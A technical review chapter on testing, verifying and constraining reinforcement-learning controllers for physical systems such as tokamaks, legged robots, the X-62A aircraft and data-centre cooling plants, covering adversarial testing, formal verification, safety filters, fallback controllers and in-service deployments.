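If a policy fails once in 1,000 runs, almost all random tests of it will pass. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) start with the cases a person would expect to be hardest and spread the remaining tests evenly. They tried this on four agents that failed in fewer than 0.3% of random tests. On a pole-balancing task, their method needed 63 tests on average to find the first failure, compared with 492 for random testing.

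Other tools look for conditions in which the agent earns a low reward. One of them needed 2,341 tests on the same task, far more than random testing, because every successful run earned the same reward, so reward could not guide the search. On another task, where conditions near the failures also earned low rewards, it needed 96 tests and outperformed every other method. Engineers therefore need more than one kind of search. Lin and colleagues also checked that their hardest cases were solvable, a check missing from the EAST test.

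Evaluations can overstate how many failures a search finds. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that some count failures recorded during training, which the finished agent may no longer make, or start from known failures and find them again. *DreamTest* reruns every case with the final agent and counts only new failures.

A search finds failures without showing how often they would happen in use. To estimate a very low rate $p$ by plain simulation, engineers need a number of runs that grows in proportion to $1/p$. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 10 million runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) instead breaks the rare event into steps that are each fairly likely:

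$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_m$$

For a plasma drifting towards the wall, $p_1$ could be the chance that it drifts 1 cm, $p_2$ the chance that it then reaches 2 cm, and so on. The program saves the simulations that reach each distance and restarts many copies from there. With five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, about 22,500 short simulations would give the same accuracy in the ideal case. The method works less well if some failures skip the steps, for instance when a sensor stops working without warning.

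Importance sampling, described in the section on recorded data as a way to judge a policy from old shots, also works here. Testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they would occur and give those results proportionally less weight. The method in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) first searches for the region where failures concentrate, then samples mostly from it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) applies importance sampling to simulated aircraft systems with failure rates of about 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 15,000. Such estimates depend on the assumed probability of each disturbance, so if gusts are twice as common as assumed, the estimate will be wrong no matter how many simulations are run.

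### Training an opponent

Engineers can also train a second policy, called an adversary, to make the first one fail. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked a simple walking policy for a four-legged robot by pushing its body with limited force. Four standard tests with random or fixed-strength pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials. An adversary using pushes within the same limits made the robot fall every time.

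The two results are compatible because a thousand trials without a fall are good evidence only that random pushes rarely topple the robot, and the adversary chose each push according to how the robot was moving. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each tried for five minutes to make the robot fall, only three succeeded, so testing by hand would probably have missed the weakness.

They then attacked a much stronger policy, which had walked a robot through an underground competition course. Errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its tilt, combined with awkward steering commands, made it lose its balance in simulation and on the real machine. Without added errors, the estimate was sometimes off by nearly that much on flat ground. Neither the errors nor the commands were enough alone to unbalance the robot, which fits the 2020 benchmark's finding that small difficulties compound.

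After retraining against the adversary, the policy withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5° and walked about as accurately as before. In a simpler experiment, however, Shi and colleagues retrained a policy against pushes from one side, and a new adversary toppled it by pushing from the other. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports the same pattern on a simulated humanoid, where each defence fixed particular failures and later attacks got around it.

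Go provides the clearest evidence that high average skill can hide a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The adversary won by leading KataGo into blunders that a person would avoid, even though it didn't play Go well itself. Human experts could learn to beat KataGo the same way.

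In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences for Go programs: training on examples of the attack, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different kind of network. The first two protected well against attacks the programs had already met, but none of the three withstood newly trained adversaries. One adversary beat the program trained over nine rounds in 81% of games, although training the adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program. During the nine rounds, some versions had looked more robust than they were because the adversary had got stuck on a poor strategy, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no attack exists.

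How much this matters for a physical machine depends on what can disturb it. A plasma doesn't search for a controller's weaknesses, so a fault that only an intelligent opponent would trigger may never appear. Racing opponents and anyone able to tamper with the sensors can look for such faults. Controllers that aren't learned can also be sensitive to the worst case. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), replacing random model errors with adversarial ones raised the largest path error from 6.5 to 8.0 metres for a learned controller and from 9.9 to 12.1 metres for the baseline controller, an increase of just over a fifth in both cases.

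### Proving that a controller is safe

Formal verification covers every state in a region, including those that engineers never test. One verification method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that must contain every state the system could reach at the next step. It repeats this and checks that none of the sets overlaps a forbidden region.

Take the water tank again, with a controller that gives 20% power at 60 °C and 10 percentage points more for each degree below that. For temperatures between 58 and 62 °C, the next minute's temperature is

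$$T' = 0.79\,T + 12.6$$

Any temperature from 58 to 62 °C therefore leads to one between 58.42 and 61.58 °C. Because the new range lies inside the old one, these two bounds are enough to prove that the water will always stay between 58 and 62 °C, whichever of the infinitely many temperatures in that range it starts from.

The other approach looks for a Lyapunov function, $V$, which acts like height in a bowl. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it has to fall at every step:

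$$V\bigl(f(x,\pi(x))\bigr) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \neq 0 \text{ with } V(x) < c$$

Here $x$ is the distance from the target state, $f$ is the model of the plant and $\pi$ is the policy. If the condition holds and the plant starts with $V$ below $c$, $V$ stays below $c$ and, for the systems engineers usually study, the state moves towards the target. In the tank, $V = (T-60)^2$ works because it falls to 0.62 times its value each minute.

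With a neural network, no formula gives the answer directly. Verification programs divide the region into small boxes, calculate limits on the network's output in each box, and subdivide any box whose limits are too loose. The number of boxes can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten divisions along each of six dimensions make a million boxes, and ten along each of 20 make $10^{20}$. Practical tools divide only where they need to, but plants with many variables remain difficult to verify.

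The stability benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. Six numbers describe its state: two for position, one for tilt and three for how fast these change. Adishchev and colleagues report that their plasma simulator has hundreds of state variables, and their policy takes 109 inputs. Proving that such a policy keeps a realistic simulated plasma stable is a much larger problem than the benchmark.

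The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which makes the calculation easier. A proof then covers the controller together with that network. It extends to the real drone only if engineers can also bound the difference between the network and the drone. Similarly, if the real water tank loses heat three times as fast as in the model, water at 58 °C cools to 57.66 °C in a minute and leaves the range that the proof guaranteed, even though the proof is correct.

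A proof can allow for some errors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that don't know the exact state of the plant. A proof that allows for larger errors covers more real machines, but it is harder to obtain, and the attempt may fail even for a controller that works well in practice.

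### A staged test plan

Each method misses something, so engineers can use them in sequence and leave the tests that put the real machine at risk until last. The table shows one such plan for an experimental tokamak that runs in short shots. The numbers are examples, and a machine that a failure would damage more needs stricter ones.

| Stage | Go on when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 3,000 new runs in each operating region pass, and a fixed amount of searching finds no failure | Any run fails |
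| Hardware in the loop | The control computer runs for an hour without a late command | Any command is late or out of range |
| Short takeovers | 30 takeovers pass, spread over several sessions | Any measurement leaves the range seen in simulation |
| Longer runs | 59 full-length runs pass | The plasma breaks a limit or operators have to take over |

In simulation, engineers should report results for each region separately, as the EAST results show, and test policies from several seeds. Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real control computer, and sometimes real actuators, to a simulated plant to check timing and wiring without risking the machine. At 10,000 commands a second, if a one-minute test has no late commands, up to 5% of one-second shots could still contain one. An hour without a late command reduces that to less than 0.1%, provided that late commands don't cluster.

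In a short takeover, a classical controller starts the plasma, hands control to the policy, and takes it back a moment later. Such tests can't reveal slow problems. One TCV policy lost control of its snowflake plasma 0.58 seconds after taking over, so it would have passed a 0.1-second trial. In the last stage, engineers can therefore lengthen the runs gradually. Salako and Muhammad cite a similar scheme for driverless cars, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a record of safe operation justifies each expansion and keeps the early risk small.

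Engineers have to fix the number of runs beforehand, because the simple bounds no longer hold if they stop testing whenever the results look good. Retraining and retesting after each failure also makes it more likely that an inadequate policy will pass. A policy that fails 5% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing 59 runs in a row. If engineers retrain it after each failed test and the first five versions all still fail 5% of the time, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Requiring 90 clean runs from each version keeps that chance below 5%.

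Even after the full plan, the failure rate on the real machine could still be as high as 5%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 shots with an unchanged policy, or 150 days at 20 shots a day. Evidence about rarer failures therefore has to come mainly from simulation, so engineers need to know how well the simulator predicts the machine. They can check this by repeating each real run in the simulator under the same starting conditions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses such pairs to correct the simulated success rate. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this correction reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when the paired results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

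## Limiting the controller while it runs, and what to fall back on

A tokamak policy that passed every stage of the test plan in the previous section could still fail in one shot out of 20. Engineers can reduce the harm by placing a safety filter between the policy and the actuators to check each command and change or block unsafe ones. The filter can be far simpler than the policy network, so engineers can analyse it more thoroughly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents such runtime protection as a practical complement to testing while full verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

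### Clamps

The simplest filter is a clamp, which replaces any command outside a fixed range with the nearest permitted value. A rate clamp limits how far a command can move in one cycle. If $u_{t-1}$ was the last command and $r$ is the largest permitted change, the new command is

$$u_t = \min\bigl(\max(u_t^{\text{policy}},\; u_{t-1}-r),\; u_{t-1}+r\bigr)$$

Suppose a clamp limits changes in a tokamak's beam power to 1 megawatt every 10 milliseconds. If the policy tries to cut the power from 8 megawatts to 2, the cut takes 60 milliseconds. The clamp protects the equipment from erratic commands, but it slows urgent ones equally.

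A clamp limits the controller's command, but the system's response can still exceed the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. A clamp kept the commanded load on the aircraft between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick, but the measured load overshot that range by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave in more complex ways than the model. A tighter clamp would have left room for the overshoot.

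A clamp can also defeat a policy that trained without it, as the minimum beam power did in one of the DIII-D tearing experiments.

### Shields

A shield blocks any command that would break a logical rule and substitutes a permitted one. To enforce some rules, the shield has to look ahead. Suppose a pump adds 2 litres a minute to a 100-litre tank and, to protect its motor, must run for at least three minutes once it starts. At 95 litres, starting the pump does not break a rule immediately, but the tank will overflow before the pump is allowed to stop. The shield therefore has to block the pump from starting whenever the tank holds more than 94 litres.

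Engineers find such states by working backwards from the forbidden ones in a simplified model with a finite list of states. This works well for valves, pumps and operating modes, but much less well for a plasma. Its position, shape and currents vary continuously, so a sufficiently detailed list would be enormous.

Another option is to restrict what the policy can choose. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), engineers certify a library of quadcopter controllers in advance, and the policy only selects which one to use. Every selection is safe under the certified model, so the commands don't need correcting afterwards. However, the policy can't perform any manoeuvre that the library lacks. The demonstration covers hovering, which is far gentler than racing.

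### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture has two complete controllers and a monitor that decides which of them drives the actuators. It pairs a high-performance controller that need not be trusted with a simpler, safe one (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A learned controller can fill the high-performance role and remain a black box because the safety argument depends only on the safe controller and the monitor.

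The monitor has to switch while the plant is still in the safe controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which that controller can recover it. Suppose a tokamak's classical controller can recover a plasma that has drifted by up to 2 cm, and detection and switching take 0.7 milliseconds. In TCV's most demanding case, a drift can nearly triple in that time, so the monitor has to act when the drift reaches about 0.75 cm.

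If engineers overestimate the region, the system switches too late, and if they underestimate it, they waste much of the learned controller's ability. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce the waste by calculating regions in advance for several safe controllers and a range of conditions, then combining the relevant regions as the machine runs. They tested this on a wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitation, not by RL. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case was under a tenth of the robot's control period, but it would span 41 control cycles at TCV.

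The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows this once the system is safe and stable. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a plant unstable. Engineers can require a wider safety margin for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away, or a minimum time between switches.

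The safe controller must also keep working when something disables the learned one. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip but in isolated virtual machines, so that a late command from the learned controller or a cyberattack on its virtual machine would not stop the safe controller. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

### Predictive safety filters

When Simplex intervenes, it discards the learned command altogether. A predictive safety filter changes the command only as much as it has to. In each cycle, it solves

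$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \left\|u_0 - u^{\text{policy}}\right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k),\;\; x_k \in X,\;\; u_k \in U,\;\; x_N \in X_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $f$ is a model of the plant, $X$ and $U$ are the sets of permitted states and commands, and $X_{\text{safe}}$ is a small set of states in which a known controller can keep the plant indefinitely. The filter passes the policy's command unchanged if the plant can still reach $X_{\text{safe}}$ afterward. It applies $u_0$ and keeps the remaining commands as a backup plan, which it can follow if the solver fails in the next cycle.

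*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that engineers don't have to describe the whole safe set in advance. But the filter needs an accurate model and, like MPC, has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. This is a drawback for engineers who chose a learned policy because MPC was too slow.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the long prediction with a condition on the present moment. An engineer writes a function $h(x)$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere, so the safe set is

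$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, it may not fall at all, so the state can't cross. For a plant that obeys $dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u$, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's:

$$u^{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \left\|u - u^{\text{policy}}\right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

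With only one constraint, a short formula gives the answer, and *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses it to avoid running a solver at every training step.

Take a car travelling at speed $v$ towards an obstacle $d$ metres ahead. If its brakes can slow it by $a$, it needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop, so a suitable function is $h = d - v^2/2a$. Working out $dh/dt$ turns the condition into a minimum braking level $b$:

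$$b \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

At 20 m/s with assumed braking of 8 m/s², the car needs 25 metres. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ per second.

| Distance to obstacle | $h$ | Least braking the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | 4 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | 6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

If the policy requests 2 m/s² of braking at 30 metres, the filter raises it to 6. A request for 7 passes unchanged.

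Suppose the road is wet, which limits braking to 5 m/s². The car now needs 40 metres to stop, but at 40 metres the filter still calculates a margin of 15 metres and requires braking of only 2 m/s². If the policy keeps commanding a constant speed, the car hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, even though the filter worked as designed. Assuming 5 m/s² everywhere would prevent the crash, but on a dry road the car would then have to allow 40 metres for a stop that takes 25.

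### Barrier functions on real machines

Jäger and colleagues describe the construction of a valid barrier function for a nonlinear machine with limited actuators as an open problem. Singletary and colleagues avoided writing one by hand. On the X-62A, their software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, at that moment. The value of $h$ is the smallest safety margin along that path. The software then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

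$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the backup has a 5% share at $h = 3$, 37% at $h = 1$ and full control at the boundary.

The filter passed all 14 tests in September 2024, keeping the aircraft within altitude limits and out of closed airspace while the pilot tried to break the limits. By the formula in the previous section, 14 passes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, though these tests were harder than ordinary flying. When the pilot kept pushing down against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently, and the filter began to intervene higher above the floor than necessary. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority. They stress that the guarantee depends on their model, which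 treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

In these flights, the supervised controller was a human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a filter to supervise a neural network trained by RL, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

In a cluttered hallway, the filter in *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) kept a real quadrotor clear of obstacles. The value of $h$ dipped slightly below zero at times because of modelling errors and changing observations. The drone also followed its requested velocity less closely whenever the filter acted.

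A safety filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its task. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) list endless cycles, runaway trajectories and unwanted resting points among the side effects. For example, a robot whose goal lies behind a wall might stop permanently in front of the wall, because every command towards the goal is unsafe and the filter always picks the nearest safe one. Jäger and colleagues add chattering, in which the filter switches on and off rapidly near the safety boundary and wears out the actuators.

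### Training with the filter or without it

Engineers can add a filter to a trained policy or train the policy with the filter in place. In the second case, the filter's corrections act as part of the plant during training. Yang and colleagues compared the options in a simple simulation where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting anything. The penalty in the table lowers the reward whenever the policy proposes an unsafe command.

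| Protection during training | Success with the filter running | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, a policy trained with the filter but without the penalty did worse than one trained with no filter at all. It had no reason to learn to avoid obstacles, because the filter always did so. Adding the penalty mostly fixed this, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

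Yang and colleagues then took policies trained with both and ran them on a humanoid robot without a filter, partly because noisy position estimates make a runtime filter hard to use. The robot avoided obstacles even when told to walk into them, and climbed 30-cm steps that tripped it under a policy trained without the safety terms. These demonstrations did not measure how often the robot fails.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, kept the filter on. A four-legged robot played against a human, either trying to get past them to a line or defending the line, and lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The filter was trained against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. The filter looks for a safe command close to the policy's and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none.

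In 20 trials on the real robot, the policy trained with the filter broke a safety rule three times and completed its task 14 times. A policy trained by ending each episode at a violation broke the rules six times and completed 11 tasks, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer for a policy trained with a reward penalty, which broke the rules 12 times. None of the other policies had a filter on the real robot, so the trials can't separate the effect of running the filter from the effect of training with it.

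The simulations can. The table shows results for the same game, with each policy playing against all the others.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Wins, filter added afterwards | Safe games, no filter | Safe games, filter added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early termination | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
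| Lagrangian | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

The policy that had the filter throughout won 77.5% of its games and played 87.9% of them safely. Adding the same filter after training made three of the four other policies safer but lowered the win rates of three of them by 10 to 22 percentage points. In a second, symmetrical game, adding it after training made all four safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy trained without the filter keeps proposing unsafe commands, so the filter constantly interrupts it.

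*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, for a single agent, a filter that blocks only truly unsafe commands leaves the best achievable safe performance unchanged. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to two opponents, but their learned filter falls well short of that ideal. With the filter on, the robot still broke the rules in about one in eight simulated games.

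### PACMAN on DIII-D

DIII-D has a common framework for running learned controllers, called PACMAN, which Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*. Its protections are much simpler than barrier functions. The software has four blocks, and data flows only forwards through them:

- The input block collects measurements and checks them for errors. It looks at whether the equilibrium reconstruction converged, whether temperatures are above zero and whether readings are too old.
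- The model block runs neural networks and other models, such as one that predicts tearing instabilities. The models can't exchange data with one another, so a fault in one doesn't spread to the rest.
- The controller block turns measurements and predictions into requests for beam power, microwave heating, gas and other actuators. A controller computes no command if any of its inputs has an error.
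- The output block compares the requests, applies minimum and maximum limits and passes the commands to lower-level software, which has limits of its own.

If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator, PACMAN carries out neither and informs the operators. gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, describes this stage as resolving conflicts, which overstates what it does. Rothstein and colleagues call the rule naive and suggest that one controller could set a base level while another adds small corrections.

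In one of the five experiments, an RL policy set the beam and microwave power. It had to follow a pressure target and create a layer inside the plasma that slows the escape of heat. The policy needed 0.8 milliseconds of computing time in each 50-millisecond cycle, and the fixed limits on each actuator still applied.

The input checks catch readings that are missing, old or impossible, but not ones that are plausible but wrong, such as the biased rotation estimates that may have misled the policy in the rotation experiment. The limits apply to each actuator separately, so they can't rule out a harmful combination of permitted commands. Rothstein and colleagues don't report how often the checks or clamps stopped a bad command, so the successful experiments are better evidence that PACMAN can run learned controllers than that its protections work.

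They warn that "inaction can potentially be more dangerous than a bad action". Suppose an instability is growing and one of a controller's sensors fails just as it is about to reduce the heating. PACMAN then sends no command. If the beams stay at their last setting, they keep driving the instability, and if they switch off abruptly, the sudden loss of pressure disturbs the plasma in a different way.

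Rothstein and colleagues propose adding default actions, such as a ramp-down, which shuts the plasma down in a planned sequence. This is better than doing nothing, but a ramp-down takes time and needs working sensors and coils. It also has to work with the machine's other protections, or it can end in a disruption, as Wang and colleagues' early shutdown did at TCV.

### Machines with no safe pause

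If the water tank's controller fails, an operator can switch off the heater and take time to decide what to do. Some machines cannot safely be switched off or stopped abruptly, so their fallback has to be another controller that can take over when the machine is already in a dangerous state. An elongated plasma without coil control drifts into the wall within milliseconds. A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 5 metres hits the ground a second later, about 20 metres further on if it was racing. A driver who brakes hard in a skid uses up grip that the car needs for steering.

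Engineers can hand control back only if the plant will still be inside the fallback's region of attraction when the fallback's first command takes effect. That region can be small. In the skid tests from the racing section, the classical Stanley controller never recovered the car from a hard skid. If it were the fallback for a racing policy, it would have to take over before the car slid far, which would rule out the drifting that made the policy fast. The best fallback for the hardest states may be a learned policy, as in Wu and colleagues' filter, but engineers then lose the simple, trusted component that justified switching.

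When an idle PID controller takes over, the actuators will jump unless its integral term has been set to match the present command. Practising the handover while the plasma is calm tests the wiring and timing, but not whether the fallback can regain control of a plasma that is already moving.

Operators react too slowly to stop fast-developing problems during a shot. Rothstein told gHale that a focused operator responds within seconds, while PACMAN typically runs in about 20 milliseconds. TCV's policy issues 10,000 commands a second. Even PACMAN is too slow for a loss of vertical control, which can develop in less than a millisecond. Operators can still set the limits and choose the fallback before a shot, stop slow-developing problems during it, and decide whether to run the next one.

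### Safety pilots on the X-62A

An aircraft at altitude gives people more time to intervene. In December 2022, learned agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. By September 2023 the programme had made 21 flights, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Writing for the Air Force in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could disengage the agent at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

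The aircraft had an automatic safeguard as well as the pilots. According to The Air Current, this system was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft nears one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is close to Simplex, with a human as the last stage. The Air Force's statement about the dogfights covers only the pilots' own switch, so it doesn't rule out automatic interventions.

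The automatic stage matters because people can be too slow even here. If 1,200 miles per hour was the two aircraft's closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. Once the aircraft is stable, though, the pilot has time to work out what happened. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet as one criterion for stopping a trial. Even an aircraft falling at 500 feet a second takes 20 seconds to lose that much height.

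The trusted fallback also sped up the research. An official quoted by Edwards Air Force Base said that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new safety questions. A tokamak team could do the same only if its fallback could reliably recover the plasma from any state a new policy had left it in.

The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept airborne targets 27 times over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. An aircraft with nobody aboard would depend on such rules much more, because a remote pilot sees less and may lose the connection.

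## Running the controller in service: drift, faults, attacks and operators

A cooling plant runs all year, whereas a tokamak shot lasts seconds and a drone race less than a minute. Over a year, scale and dirt build up in the plant's heat exchangers, technicians recalibrate sensors and managers change the targets. The people around the controller also change how they work. Data centres and commercial buildings have some of the longest public records of learned control in service.

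### From advice to direct control

In 2016 a learned system began recommending cooling settings for Google's data centres, and operators decided whether to apply them. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from it, for example to spread the cooling load over more machines. But applying the recommendations took too much effort, and the operators asked whether the system could act on its own. By 2018 it was doing so in several data centres.

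Every five minutes, Google's cloud software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different commands would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards low-confidence commands and any that would break the operators' safety limits. The local control system then checks the chosen commands against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and control returns smoothly to the plant's older rules. Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

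Cooling efficiency was initially 12% better than before AI control and about 30% better after nine months, though other changes at the sites may have contributed. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that an earlier figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy attributed to the 2016 recommendations, was criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

Whether Google's controller used RL is also disputed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as RL without a public primary source showing that it wasn't predictive control. However, a team from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane later described its own RL algorithm as similar to Google's. That team's experiments are better documented.

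### Two commercial buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller called BCOOLER that ran at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At both sites, chillers cool the water that cools the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

BCOOLER has no network that outputs commands directly. Every five minutes it generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, and ten networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited measurement over the next 15 minutes. If $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma$ their spread, BCOOLER normally chooses

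$$a_t = \arg\min_a\,\bigl(\mu_E(a)+\sigma_E(a)\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_k(a)+\sigma_k(a)\le u_k$$

where $E$ is energy use and $u_k$ is the upper limit on measurement $k$. With a limit of 45 °F (7.2 °C) on water temperature, a command with a prediction of 44.5 °F passes if the spread is 0.3 but not if it is 0.8. In 5% of steps, BCOOLER instead favours promising commands with uncertain effects, to collect more informative data.

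The researchers alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's hand-written rules for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use building, and kept within the limits about as often as the rules did. Trane had tuned its rules before the trial, so savings at a typical plant might be larger. But both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, and BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high load, so savings over a full year may be smaller.

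The old rules had rarely varied their commands, so their records made poor training data. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, and their predictions barely depended on the commands. Luo and colleagues found this by testing the networks against known engineering relationships. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons. Choosing better inputs helped, but the team eventually trained only on data from the days when BCOOLER was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data.

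Defining the limits also took work, because the facility managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to write their limits as formulas. The final list had 59 limits on commands and 24 on measurements, and at times no command satisfied them all. The new limits also prohibited some actions that the existing controller had taken. The team and Trane relaxed several limits, which was reasonable here because the existing controller's operation had shown that they were too strict.

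A Trane operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept BCOOLER's commands. Control returned to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted command. Trane and the research team could also switch it off whenever its recommendations worried them, and only Trane could switch it back on.

### Deployments since 2022

*Deploying Reinforcement Learning based Economizer Optimization at Scale* (Cui, Yap and colleagues, 2023) describes RL policies at Amazon that recommend when more than 10,000 rooftop HVAC units should draw in outdoor air. Operators enter the settings by hand, partly because they don't yet trust the algorithm.

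Zhan, Zhu and colleagues gave a policy direct control of the fans and water valves that cool a production data centre (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained it on the plant's records because they considered existing simulators too inaccurate. Meta instead trained in a simulator and began a pilot in 2021 (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024).

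| | What the policy sets | Who applies it | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Outdoor-air limits for rooftop units | Operators | 5% less power for one unit, estimated from historical data |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fan speeds and valve openings | The policy | 14–21% less cooling energy, with no violations in 2,000 hours |
| Meta | Amount of air supplied | The policy | 20% less fan energy and 4% less water in one pilot region |

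These percentages aren't comparable, since fans are only one part of a cooling system. Amazon withheld its results from live use. The 2,000 hours without a violation are encouraging, but by the formula in the testing section they are consistent with a violation about every 28 days.

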